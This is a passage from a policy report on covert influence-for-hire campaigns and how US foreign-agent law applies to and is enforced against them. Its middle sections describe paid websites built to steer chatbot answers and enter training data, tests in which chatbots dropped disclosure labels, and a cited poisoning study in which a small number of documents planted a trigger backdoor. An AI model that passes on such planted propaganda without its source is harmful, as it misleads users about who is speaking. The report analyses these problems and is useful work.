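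Alarm about influence campaigns may also do harm. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) argues that researchers have never settled how much media change what people think, and that new technology keeps reviving the belief that the effect is powerful and direct. Leaders who accept that belief may stop trusting their own voters, and exaggerated fears of foreign interference may damage confidence in elections as much as the interference does. That is a good reason not to treat every network of fake accounts as an attack on democracy.

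Campaigns may still have effects that studies have failed to detect. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could easily miss a one-point shift, which is enough to decide a close race. Most of the evidence also comes from wealthy countries at peace. According to CREST, researchers have barely studied influence operations in conflicts, where a false rumour could have consequences within hours and people may have fewer ways to check it.

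### Changing the subject

The best recent evidence that the campaigns have an effect is about what people discuss. Storm-1516 is a Russian network that has planted invented stories in the West since 2023. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, measured how far 11 of those stories spread on X. They explained their method to Jackson and Hendrix in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026).

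All 11 stories accused Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, or his family of corrupt extravagance. One claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Most of the stories contained a word that hardly anyone had used about him before, so the researchers measured the share of posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained that word. The share was close to zero before a story appeared. In the week after, the stories made up an average of about 8% of all posts about him.

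This is a large share for a made-up story, and the low starting point makes it hard to attribute the rise to anything else. The 11 stories were unusually well documented, though, so they may have spread further than most. Posts that mock or debunk the Cartier story also contain the word "Cartier", as do posts by influencers who work with the Russians, so the 8% doesn't show how many people believed the stories. But Linvill argues that the campaign isn't mainly trying to change beliefs. If politicians see a topic everywhere, they may assume that voters care about it and act accordingly.

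A few prominent people can also spread a story as widely as thousands of avatars. Members of the US Congress repeated a story that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, which DC Weekly had helped to spread. In April 2026, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had repeated another of the network's inventions. Repetition by politicians may be the other route that CREST's finding on low direct exposure leaves open, since a story can reach many people who never see the original post. This kind of exposure is hard to buy reliably, because a firm cannot make a politician repeat its story.

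Chatbots are a newer way to reach people. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is attentive and probably expects a neutral answer. This is much closer to the conditions of the persuasion experiments than seeing a comment in a feed, and the firm pays nothing for the delivery. The number of voters who received such answers is unknown.

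Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia make the strongest claim about what automated campaigns can do. They describe a seven-day health campaign that reached more than 85,000 people, 347 of whom repeated its talking points. Searches for "natural heart supplements" rose by 35% among the people it targeted. It is unclear from their account whether the campaign ran on live platforms or in a simulation. If these were real people, about 0.4% of those reached repeated the message. The rise in searches would be more impressive, but judging it requires a comparison with similar people who did not see the campaign.

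### What the client believes

A firm can make a profit without persuading voters if it persuades its client, who usually has no good way to check the results. A firm that has no effect can easily look successful in elections, because in races with two serious candidates it will be on the winning side about half the time, and more often if it works mainly for incumbents. Tal Hanan's claim of 27 successes in 33 presidential campaigns would therefore be weak evidence that his methods work, even if it were true.

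Firms can also buy the engagement figures they report to clients. A 2022 study co-written by Dek and cited by the University of Cambridge found that about €10 would buy some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. A firm can therefore show its client impressive figures after spending a few hundred euros. AI makes such reports cheaper and better written, as Dark Clark's operators had found, so it lowers the cost of winning and keeping clients even when it doesn't improve distribution.

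Fear of AI propaganda also helps sell these services. A minister who has read that AI can secretly reshape public opinion may want to buy such a service, or worry that a rival already has. Low reach alone is therefore unlikely to drive firms out of the market. A client who learns that a campaign failed might stop paying, but the firm that ran it is best placed to tell the client and has a financial reason not to.

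## What does the US foreign-agent law require, and whom does it miss?

FARA, the American disclosure law for foreign agents, applies whether or not a campaign persuades anyone. Congress passed it mainly in response to Nazi propaganda. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld the law against a challenge from a California politician who wanted to show three Canadian films and objected that the law classified them as "political propaganda". The Court reasoned that the law's disclosures help the public evaluate such material.

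The law's duties fall on the agent. A foreign client that hires one doesn't have to file anything.

### Who counts as an agent

The statute, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, defines a foreign principal broadly. The term covers foreign governments and political parties, companies organised under foreign law or based mainly abroad, and most individuals outside the United States, including American citizens whose permanent home is in another country. An influence-for-hire firm in Tel Aviv is therefore a foreign principal, whoever its client is.

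An agent is anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal and does one of the kinds of work the statute lists. An agent does not need a contract. The definition also covers people who take instructions from an intermediary, such as an advertising agency, if a foreign principal directs the intermediary or provides most of its money.

"Request" is the hardest of these words to apply, because foreign governments ask Americans for things all the time. In 1982 a federal appeals court considered the word in a case about the Irish Northern Aid Committee, an American group that raised money for Irish republicans. The court distinguished a general appeal to the public from asking particular people to follow a particular course of action. On that reading, a supporter who reposts a foreign minister's video is not an agent, but an influencer who posts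 it because the ministry asked probably is.

Under FARA, prosecutors do not have to prove the specific identity of a foreign principal outside the United States, which is especially useful against covert firms. They must still show that a foreign principal existed and that the defendant acted for it, but they could win without establishing whether a ministry or a political party paid. Messages between an American freelancer and a firm abroad might be enough, since the firm is itself a foreign principal. This makes FARA easier to enforce than a register under which prosecutors must name the ultimate client.

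### Which work counts, and where

The statute lists four kinds of work: political activity; acting as a publicity agent, public relations counsel, information-service employee or political consultant; handling money for the principal; and representing the principal before the US government. Political activity means anything intended to influence American officials or any section of the public on US policy, or on the political interests of a foreign government or party. Everything-PR's *DOJ FARA Warning* (2026) reports that a Justice Department warning of 16 September 2026 named public demonstrations as covered activity.

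The law covers publicity agents, meaning anyone who publishes or spreads information "of any kind" for a foreign principal. That definition easily covers comments from fake accounts, and it doesn't mention politics. A firm would therefore gain little by arguing that a smear about a candidate's private life isn't political activity because it may have nothing to do with policy.

The bigger obstacle is geographical, because each of the four categories contains the words "within the United States". This wording suggests that an employee of a firm in Israel who posts a comment read by a voter in Ohio has not acted within the United States. The definition of political activity already requires an American audience. If that were enough, the statute would not also need to require that the agent engage in the activity within the United States. American courts also presume that a law applies only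 inside the country unless Congress has clearly extended it further.

The statute covers agents who act "directly or through any other person", so prosecutors can argue that a foreign firm that hires an American to post for it has a presence in the country through that person. They could make a similar but weaker argument about a firm that buys advertisements from an American platform.

The labelling rule is clearer. It applies only to a "person within the United States who is an agent of a foreign principal" and who must register, so a firm that works entirely from its own office abroad does not have to label anything.

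### Exemptions

Several of the exemptions, such as those for diplomats and for lawyers in court, have little to do with this trade. Others could matter a good deal:

- **Commerce.** The law exempts private, non-political work for a foreign principal's genuine trade, and other activities that do not mainly serve a foreign interest. A foreign manufacturer that pays for attacks on a rival's products could try to use this.
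- **Lobbying.** An agent of a foreign company or individual can register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 instead, which demands less detail. The statute does not offer this option to agents of foreign governments or parties.
- **Scholarship.** Genuine academic and scientific work is exempt. The department's regulations withhold this exemption from anyone who engages in political activity for the principal, so an invented think tank should not qualify.

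Genuine journalism does not make a news organisation an agent under the law, provided the organisation is at least 80% American-owned and no foreign principal directs or finances it.

The labelling rule covers only agents who must register, so exempt agents do not have to label what they publish. A lobbying firm that openly represents a foreign car maker, for example, may publish articles without a FARA label, and readers would have to check the lobbying register to learn who paid.

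The lobbying exemption also creates an incentive to put a company between the foreign government and the agent. To prevent this, the regulations deny the exemption when a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary, but investigators still have to discover who benefits.

### Filings and penalties

An agent must register within ten days of agreeing to the work and before starting it. The registration, made under oath, lists the agent's staff and foreign principals, includes copies of the contracts and itemises money received and spent. The agent must update it every six months and report any change to a contract within ten days. The agent must also file copies of any material it distributes for the principal within 48 hours of sending it out. The material must carry a conspicuous statement that the agent is distributing it on behalf of the foreign principal and that the Justice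 Department holds more information.

The law also forbids fees that depend on the success of political activities. A client listed in the US register therefore can't protect itself from exaggerated results by paying its agent only if public opinion shifts.

A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, although general sentencing law permits larger fines. The maximum for a missing label is six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. "Wilfully" generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. This requirement protects freelancers who believed the customer was an ordinary marketing company, but it also helps those who falsely claim they believed it.

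Officers and directors are personally responsible for making their company register, and dissolving the company does not release them. This rule is useful in a trade where firms such as Psy-Group close and their staff start new ones, but it applies only if the original firm had to register.

### Section 951

People often confuse FARA with section 951 of title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Any kind of activity can qualify, including watching a dissident's house, so prosecutors don't have to show that the work involved politics or publicity.

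Section 951 is narrower in other respects. It covers agents of governments, not of foreign companies or opposition parties, and the agent must have agreed to operate under the government's direction or control, so a mere request is not enough. It also excludes people engaged in a "legal commercial transaction". An influence firm could cite its signed contract to claim that exclusion, but prosecutors would reply that work done in breach of FARA isn't legal.

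### The five-country contract, with American voters

If the United States is country E in the five-country example, the ministry in A is a foreign principal and has no duty to register. The AI company in C sells the same service to everyone and takes no direction from the ministry, so it is very unlikely to be an agent. The account sellers in D are outside the United States. The firm in B plainly acts for the ministry but works entirely from outside the United States. Whether it must register depends on the disputed words about place, and it has no duty to label its posts. Section 951 has the same geographical limit.

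A third law, the federal election law, applies more clearly. It forbids foreign nationals to contribute money or anything else of value to a federal, state or local election in the United States, or to spend money on one themselves. It borrows FARA's definition of a foreign principal but leaves out American citizens, so it covers both the ministry and the firm, even if they are outside the United States. In 2011, however, a federal court read the ban on independent spending as covering only messages that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat. A message saying "Reject Smith on Tuesday" would therefore be illegal, but an invented story that Smith had assaulted a colleague might not be if it didn't mention the vote.

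FARA fits much better if the firm in B hires freelancers in Ohio, because they act within the United States at the firm's request, and the firm acts there through them. The remaining difficulty is what the freelancers knew, since BlackCore's suspected orders on Fiverr show that a freelancer may learn very little about a customer.

If the client is an American campaign, as it would have been if Donald Trump's team had accepted Psy-Group's offer in 2016, FARA usually does not apply and only election law matters. Election law lets the campaign buy services from a foreign firm at the market price, because paying a foreigner is not the same as accepting a contribution from one. The firm could not offer its avatars free or at a discount. Federal Election Commission rules also bar foreigners from taking part in the campaign's decisions about election spending, but this is hard to enforce when the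 foreigner's job is to advise on strategy. None of these rules forbids the fake accounts.

| Contract | FARA | Section 951 | Ban on foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry, all work done abroad | Disputed, and no duty to label | Probably does not apply | Covers spending on express calls to vote for or against a candidate |
| Foreign ministry, some work done by people in the US | Applies if they know enough to violate it wilfully | Applies if they agreed to the government's direction or control | As above |
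| American campaign, foreign firm | Usually does not apply | Does not apply | Allows paid services, bars gifts and a part in spending decisions |
| Foreign company, American lobbying firm | Exempt if the firm registers as a lobbyist and no government is the main beneficiary | Does not apply | Matters only if the work concerns an election |

The law is therefore weakest in the cases in the first and third rows, which cover most of the covert firms whose American work is publicly known. It works best on people in the United States who have a foreign client and are willing to name it.

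### A firm that registered

Clock Tower X, an Ohio company owned by Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, is one of those. Its client, Havas Media Germany, is the Frankfurt arm of a French advertising group and was working for the Israeli government. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) dates the signing of their contract to 8 September 2025. Clock Tower X registered on 18 September, the last day the law allowed.

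The contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of the year, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025). Responsible Statecraft reported that at least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on services such as TikTok and YouTube, and that the target was at least 50 million impressions a month. The firm also promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", meaning that it would publish material it hoped chatbots such as ChatGPT would use in their answers.

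The work grew quickly. A later contract provided a $6 million lump sum and another $3 million for advertising, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed an agreement for $4.5 million a month from April to October, for a total of $31.5 million.

These sums add up to the $46.5 million total in Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) if the $9 million came on top of the original $6 million. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) describes the first contract as expanding from $6 million to $9 million, which would make the total $40.5 million. Not all of this money is for influencing chatbots, because the contract also covers advertising. Responsible Statecraft reports a mass texting campaign and $500,000 of advertisements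 placed through a subsidiary of Salem Media, a conservative media company.

The register contains a lot of information about this campaign. A Department of Justice list shows that Clock Tower X filed informational materials 38 times between 18 May and 2 August 2026, and it also shows forms for eight individuals. Staff who work on a foreign principal's behalf must file their own forms unless their duties are clerical or similar, and in July the firm submitted one for a graphic designer. Nobody outside BlackCore has nearly this much information about its work in France.

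Yet the June agreement shows how little an agent can disclose about what the money buys. It describes each of the seven monthly payments only as "Digital Advertising". The campaign's stated purpose on the accompanying form is to combat antisemitism in the United States, but the websites also promote military cooperation with Israel and accuse journalists in Gaza of links to terrorism. Readers can notice this difference only by comparing the form with the published material.

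### What the chatbots did with the label

Parscale's team had created nine websites by April 2026, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). To decide what to put on them, the team built a simulated AI platform and tested which content it picked up. Well-sourced, tightly organised pages in a factual tone did best. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew did this work, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but a publisher can make its information more likely to be retrieved.

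All the sites carry the FARA statement at the bottom of the page, but few people see it there because most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month. The label helps the campaign's intended audience only if the chatbot repeats it.

Drop Site News asked five chatbots for the latest news from paxpoint.org, one of the firm's sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli campaign, while Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot did not.

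This test was fairly easy because the question named the site and the chatbot only had to find what was written there. Ordinary users don't know the site exists. When Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes", and its top source was allyvia.org, another of Parscale's sites. YAC News notes that the answer didn't disclose that a foreign government had paid for the site. The tests show that a chatbot's answer can omit a label that appears on its source website, but there are too few tests to show how often this happens.

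In Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the Drop Site investigation, a Perplexity spokesperson defends the company by saying that it gives people citations so they can read the originals and reach their own conclusions. Anyone who follows the link and scrolls down will find the label. But someone who has already received a one-word answer has little reason to do so, and the theory behind FARA is that people learn who is speaking when they receive the message.

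The websites have not been shown to change what chatbots say about Israel. When Axios searched ChatGPT with language taken from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. Parscale's team told Axios that it was seeing success but would not publish its data.

Tests of other propaganda have had mixed results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with the ratings company NewsGuard, concluded that chatbots had done surprisingly well. In October, Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large had repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each. The second study deliberately used subjects with little or no mainstream coverage,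 where a chatbot has few other sources. Gaza is one of the most heavily reported subjects in the world, so Parscale's sites compete with many more sources on general questions about it. They probably have a better chance of influencing answers to narrow questions.

### Training data

A label is even easier to lose when a chatbot is trained on a page than when it looks the page up. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive AI companies use to train language models, began collecting the Clock Tower sites early in 2026, according to Correio do Brasil. AI companies commonly strip menus and footers from pages before training, and these sites put the label in the footer. Even if the label survives, a model that has learned an argument from thousands of pages normally can't identify its source for a user.

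The pages' presence in the archive does not prove that any company trained a model on them, or that they changed a model's answers. Drop Site News cites an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden vulnerability in a model of any size. That vulnerability made the models produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. Changing how a model answers questions on a subject covered by millions of its training documents is probably much harder.

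### A website that denied having a sponsor

The case of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy shows that the register can still help when a website misleads its readers. *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) reports that this supposed American research institute published 124 papers totalling more than 560,000 words between 6 and 14 August 2026. Nearly all the headlines were questions that someone might type into a chatbot, and no paper had a named author. On its website, the institute originally claimed to have no outside funding.

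The Guardian linked it to Piro, a New York media company, through Piro's filings with the Justice Department, which showed that Piro was distributing the papers for Havas Media Germany, which had a contract with Israel's government advertising agency. According to Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, Piro described a $100,000 campaign in the filings. Piro found in its tests that ChatGPT and other models were drawing on the papers, but when Novara Media tested three chatbots, it found none that used the papers as a source.

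Journalists could name the client within weeks because a company in New York had filed the paperwork. But a chatbot that read only the website would have found a statement denying outside funding, and a careful one might have repeated it to users.

### Could better labels solve this?

FARA requires the agent who distributes the material to label it, and Clock Tower X meets this duty by putting a sufficiently conspicuous statement on its pages. The AI company is not Israel's agent, so it breaks no rule if its chatbot leaves the statement out. Newspapers that quote a foreign agent's press release have never had to repeat the label either, but a reporter would normally say whose press release it was, and readers could complain to the editor if not.

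The existing labelling regulation was written for print, broadcasting and film. In January 2025 the Justice Department proposed rules that would update the labelling requirements for websites and social media. Clearer rules would help visitors to the sites and might also help chatbots, because a statement at the top of an article is more likely to survive processing than one in the footer. The department could also require agents to include a version of the label in a standard format that software can recognise.

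Any such rule would bind only the agent. The statute lets the Attorney General define what makes a label conspicuous, but gives no power to tell AI companies what to do with one. Making chatbots pass the label on would take a new law or a voluntary decision by the companies. Drop Site's results suggest that at least three chatbots can already do so when they can read the label.

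## How has the US law been enforced?

Clock Tower X registered in September 2025, seven months after the Justice Department told its prosecutors to bring fewer criminal cases under FARA. Prosecutors had used the law often in the 1940s, hardly ever in the 1970s and 1980s, and regularly again from 2018.

### Long disuse and a critical audit

FARA.us, a specialist legal site, counts 19 criminal FARA cases in the Second World War era, with 36 convictions, and 12 more between 1946 and 1966, with 13 convictions. This early record contradicts the conventional wisdom, summed up in the speech *Deputy Assistant Attorney General for the National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*, that FARA went unenforced for nearly 80 years.

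Criminal enforcement slowed between 1967 and 1987, when the Justice Department concentrated on civil actions and brought only two criminal cases, neither of which produced a FARA conviction. It brought ten criminal cases between 1988 and 2018, four of which ended in guilty pleas in 2018.

In 2016 the Justice Department's Inspector General published an audit requested by the House of Representatives. According to the law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), the audit found that registrations had declined over decades and that the department had no comprehensive strategy for enforcing the law. Different parts of the department disagreed about the purpose of FARA cases. The audit also pointed to the lobbying exemption and to the department's limited civil powers to make people hand over information.

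Russia's interference in the 2016 election then made foreign influence a priority. Special Counsel Robert Mueller, who investigated the interference, obtained guilty pleas from Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, and from Rick Gates, the deputy to whom Psy-Group had pitched Project Rome. Both admitted to a conspiracy that included unregistered work for Ukraine's government. The FBI also set up a Foreign Influence Task Force. Another law firm's review, Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025*, explains that FBI counterintelligence had previously focused on people who secretly collected national security information. The task force instead looked for efforts to sway policy and public opinion, which led to a number of criminal investigations.

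One case from the revival involved a service that covert firms also sell. Avenue Strategies, an American lobbying firm, had registered as an agent of Qatar's embassy. Its owner, Barry Bennett, and a consultant, Douglas Watts, then set up a separate company, Yemen Watch, which ran a $773,000 campaign against Saudi Arabia with social media posts, opinion articles and a documentary series. They did not register the company or mention it in Avenue Strategies' filings. In January 2024 both men signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors suspend a case and drop it if the defendant meets certain conditions. They paid fines of $100,000 and $25,000, together about a sixth of the campaign's cost.

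### The Internet Research Agency and Concord

In February 2018, Special Counsel Robert Mueller brought the first big case against an influence operation run from abroad. He charged the Internet Research Agency, 13 Russians and two companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, Concord Management and Consulting and Concord Catering. Prosecutors said the agency's staff, funded by Concord, had posed as Americans online, bought advertisements and persuaded real Americans to hold rallies.

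The indictment's main count was conspiracy to defraud the United States, a crime that includes deceitful schemes to obstruct a government agency's work. No one was charged with violating FARA itself. Prosecutors argued that the defendants, by hiding who they were, had prevented the Justice Department from administering FARA and the Federal Election Commission from policing foreign spending. The judge accepted that prosecutors could bring this charge without proving a separate FARA violation. They could therefore largely avoid arguing over whether someone typing in St Petersburg acts "within the United States".

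Prosecutors had no defendant to try until Concord Management hired American lawyers and pleaded not guilty, which gave it a defendant's right to see evidence. In January 2019, prosecutors reported that someone had published files from the case online, some of them altered, in an apparent attempt to discredit the investigation.

In March 2020, weeks before the trial, the department dropped the charges against both Concord companies. It argued that Concord was using the court to obtain sensitive information while facing no real risk of punishment. A company can't go to prison, and an American court would have struggled to collect a fine in Russia. The charges against the agency and the 13 individuals remained, but none of those defendants had appeared in court.

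A foreign influence firm could do the same. In the five-country example, the firm in B could send lawyers to E, learn how E's investigators traced its avatars, and ignore the verdict.

### Tenet Media

In September 2024, prosecutors in New York charged Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT. The indictment, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Recent Cases*, alleges that they and RT spent nearly $10 million financing an American company that produced online videos. The company, Tenet Media in Tennessee, paid well-known right-wing commentators. The two employees allegedly used false identities, and RT sent the money through shell companies in several countries.

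Tenet Media published more than 2,000 videos, which drew over 16 million views on YouTube. That is about 8,000 views per video and 60 cents per view, although the company also published on other services. RT was paying mainly for commentators who already had audiences, and AI does little to lower their fees.

Unlike the 2018 case, this one included FARA charges. They rest on the idea that people abroad can violate FARA through an American company, which is the most promising way to apply the law to a foreign influence firm. But both defendants were at large, so no one has contested the charges in court. The indictment did not charge anyone at Tenet Media, although the company was in the United States.

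### The Bondi memorandum

On 5 February 2025, her first day as Attorney General, Pam Bondi issued a memorandum that disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". In it, she also told the FARA Unit, which runs the register, to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance.

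According to FARA.us, it was unclear whether prosecutors could still charge someone for unregistered public relations work for a foreign government. An influence-for-hire firm looks even safer from prosecution under this policy, because it is a private company and its avatars don't normally steal secrets. A firm that also hacks officials' accounts, as Team Jorge did, would be closer to the conduct that prosecutors could still charge.

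The memorandum changed only the department's policy, and wilful failure to register is still a crime under the statute. An Attorney General can rescind the memorandum at any time, and prosecutors have five years from an agent's last act to bring charges, so Saul Ewing advises clients to consider what a future administration might do.

### Civil enforcement and guidance

Civil enforcement is a poor substitute for prosecuting covert work. The Justice Department cannot impose civil fines under FARA. It can ask a court to order someone to comply or to stop acting as an agent, but a recent ruling has narrowed that power.

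In May 2022 the Justice Department sued Stephen Wynn, a casino magnate, to make him register as a foreign agent. It alleged that he had told Trump that the Chinese government wanted a Chinese national removed from the United States. The suit was the department's first of its kind in more than 30 years, according to Jenner & Block's *FARA Unit Enters Landmark DPAs to Resolve Lobbyists' FARA Violations*. A judge dismissed the suit within six months. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal, holding that an agent's duty to register ends when the work for the foreign principal ends.

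Influence operations often end before anyone identifies the firm behind them. In France, most of the central avatars disappeared about three months before Viginum published its technical report. If an American freelancer had worked on a similar operation, the government would probably have been unable to sue to compel registration by then. The Wynn ruling does not bind courts in other parts of the country, though they may well follow it.

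Public guidance is limited in a different way, because a firm that sells fake accounts is unlikely to ask for it. The FARA Unit issues opinions to people who ask whether planned work requires registration, which helps a cautious broadcaster. Mayer Brown analysed 17 of these opinions, which appeared briefly on the department's website in 2025. In one, the unit told the American subsidiary of a foreign state media company to register, even though the company described its planned programmes as cultural and non-political.

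### Mixed signals in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Trump issued a presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence. It directed the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to pursue FARA and money-laundering charges against non-governmental organisations, Americans living abroad and Americans with close foreign ties if they might be supporting domestic terrorism. Bondi had narrowed the use of criminal FARA charges seven months earlier, but the memorandum encouraged their use against different targets.

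By May 2026 no prosecution had followed, according to Saul Ewing. The Militant's *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026) reports that in July three left-wing organisations, including The People's Forum, received federal subpoenas for their financial records and contributors' names. The Militant is a socialist weekly that opposes FARA. A subpoena does not show that an organisation worked for a foreign government.

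In August 2026, less than a week after Todd Blanche became Attorney General, the department also announced that it was considering a final rule to revise the FARA regulations. It had asked for comments in December 2021 and published draft rules in January 2025, which drew 16 substantive comments. The law firm Covington quotes the department as planning to adopt "many, but not all" of the draft's proposals, with wider exemptions for corporations and law firms and clearer instructions for labelling digital material. That summary doesn't mention firms that work entirely from abroad.

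The department gave no date for the rule. None of the posts listed on FARA.us up to November 2026 announced its publication, so it had probably not appeared by then.

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department publicly warned that unregistered agents could face civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). The department mentioned intermediaries, false affiliations and covert funding, all of which influence-for-hire firms use, and said that foreign citizens can also be prosecuted. But it described the duty to register as applying when a person "acts in the United States", so the warning does not resolve the problem of agents who work from abroad.

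Wiley thought the warning might signal more enforcement, but the next two major developments were mixed. On 2 October a judge sentenced David Rivera, a former Republican congressman, to ten years in prison for secretly lobbying for Venezuela. On 13 October, weeks before Sue Mi Terry's trial, the department suspended its case against her. Prosecutors had accused Terry, a former CIA analyst, of working for South Korea's intelligence service.

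### Who was within reach?

| Case | Main law | Where the defendants were | Their role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency and Concord | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Russia | Troll farm and its alleged funders | No trial; prosecutors dropped the Concord charges in 2020 |
| Stephen Wynn | FARA, civil suit | United States | Casino magnate | Dismissal in 2022, upheld in 2024 |
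| Uhuru defendants | Section 951 | United States | Political activists | Conviction for conspiracy in 2024, upheld in 2026; probation |
| Their alleged Russian handlers | Section 951 | Russia | Head of a Moscow organisation and two intelligence officers | Still at large in August 2026 |
| Henry Cuellar | Ban on officials acting as foreign agents | Texas | Member of Congress | Dismissal of the foreign-agent charges in 2025, then a pardon for the rest |
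| Sue Mi Terry | FARA | New York | Think-tank analyst | One-year deferral in 2026, then dismissal if she complies |
| RT employees | FARA | Russia | Staff of a state broadcaster | No trial |
| Linda Sun | FARA | New York | Aide to two state governors | Mistrial in 2025, retrial due in January 2027 |
| David Rivera | FARA | Miami | Former congressman who ran a consultancy | Conviction and ten-year sentence in 2026 |

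None of these convictions was of an influence firm based abroad, and the case summaries on FARA.us back to 1992 include no such conviction. It is less certain that there has never been one, because the 49 convictions between the start of the war and 1966 included organisations, and the totals don't show where those were based. Absent defendants are an old problem, as one defendant from the post-war years fled and never faced extradition.

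No FARA case against a foreign firm has reached a verdict, so the table can't show how a court would rule on such charges. Prosecutors have rarely tried to bring such a case. The FBI investigated Psy-Group without seeking an indictment, and the Internet Research Agency was the only defendant in the table that resembled a covert influence firm.

Rivera came closest to being a convicted influence contractor. His consulting company had a $50 million contract with an American affiliate of Venezuela's state oil company, and prosecutors said its real purpose was to improve relations between Washington and Nicolás Maduro's government. Secretary of State Marco Rubio testified that Rivera had never mentioned the contract, according to PBS News' *Former GOP Rep. David Rivera sentenced to 10 years* (2026). But Rivera sold access to old friends, and did so in person. The jury also convicted him of money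 laundering, so his ten-year sentence is not for the FARA offence alone. He plans to appeal and has applied for a pardon.

### What investigators could prove in the Uhuru case

The Uhuru case shows how American investigators can connect a foreign sponsor to the people who do its work. The defendants were three members of the African People's Socialist Party, which leads the Uhuru movement, and a former member who had founded another group. The appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Romain* (Pryor, 2026), describes their dealings with Aleksandr Ionov, who ran a Moscow organisation and worked with Russia's security service, the FSB.

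Ionov paid for trips to Moscow, requested pro-Russian statements and promised $12,000 for a tour of demonstrations in four American cities. He sent only $7,000. His colleagues asked for links or a report showing where the demonstrations took place and how many people attended. Yeshitela, the party's chairman, thought Ionov had to justify the spending to someone else.

The FBI could prove that he was right. Agents examined data from the iCloud accounts of Ionov and the party members and found that Ionov reported to two FSB officers, one of whom had supplied the money. Viginum had no such evidence of a client in France. The FBI obtained its evidence because Ionov, who was in Moscow, had used an American company's cloud storage. A firm that kept its files on its own servers in B would be much harder to investigate in this way.

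The jury acquitted the three party members of acting as unregistered Russian agents but convicted all four defendants of conspiring to do so. On appeal, they argued that the government was punishing political speech. The court replied that section 951 applies regardless of an agent's message, and that agents who notify the Attorney General can say whatever they like. It therefore applied a less demanding constitutional test than it would for a law aimed at particular opinions. The decision concerned section 951, but prosecutors could use a similar argument to defend FARA's registration requirement.

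The four received probation. Ionov and the FSB officers, who had the money and chose the themes, never came to court.

### Did the retreat end selective prosecution or remove a deterrent?

Bondi's memorandum justified the new policy partly as a way to prevent "weaponization" and abuses of prosecutorial discretion. FARA's breadth gives this argument some force, because the more people a law covers, the more depends on whom prosecutors choose to charge. In a brief supporting Terry's attempt to have her case dismissed, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the law's terms could cover journalists, media organisations and non-profits with foreign connections (described in the Knight Institute's *United States v. Terry*).

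Terry also argued that prosecutors had singled her out over work for one of America's closest allies. The department answered that the law covers undisclosed work for any foreign principal. In October 2026, it suspended the case, saying only that this best served her interests and those of the United States.

Prosecutors have not applied the policy consistently enough to show that selective prosecution has ended. They took Rivera to trial but dropped the case against Terry, whose conduct looks more like traditional espionage than Rivera's lobbying does. Terry admitted giving South Korean intelligence officers her notes from a private meeting with the Secretary of State, though she admitted no wrongdoing. She also accepted designer goods, 19 restaurant meals and $37,000 for a programme she ran, according to The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026).

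Cuellar's case supports the same conclusion. Prosecutors cited the memorandum when they dropped the foreign-agent charges against him, but they continued to prosecute Sun, whose alleged work for China included influencing what New York's governors said about Taiwan and the Uyghurs. Mayer Brown suggests being an elected official may have helped Cuellar. The firm also thinks prosecutors now care more about whether someone worked for an adversary, or acted secretly while a government employee, than about whether the case involved espionage in the usual sense.

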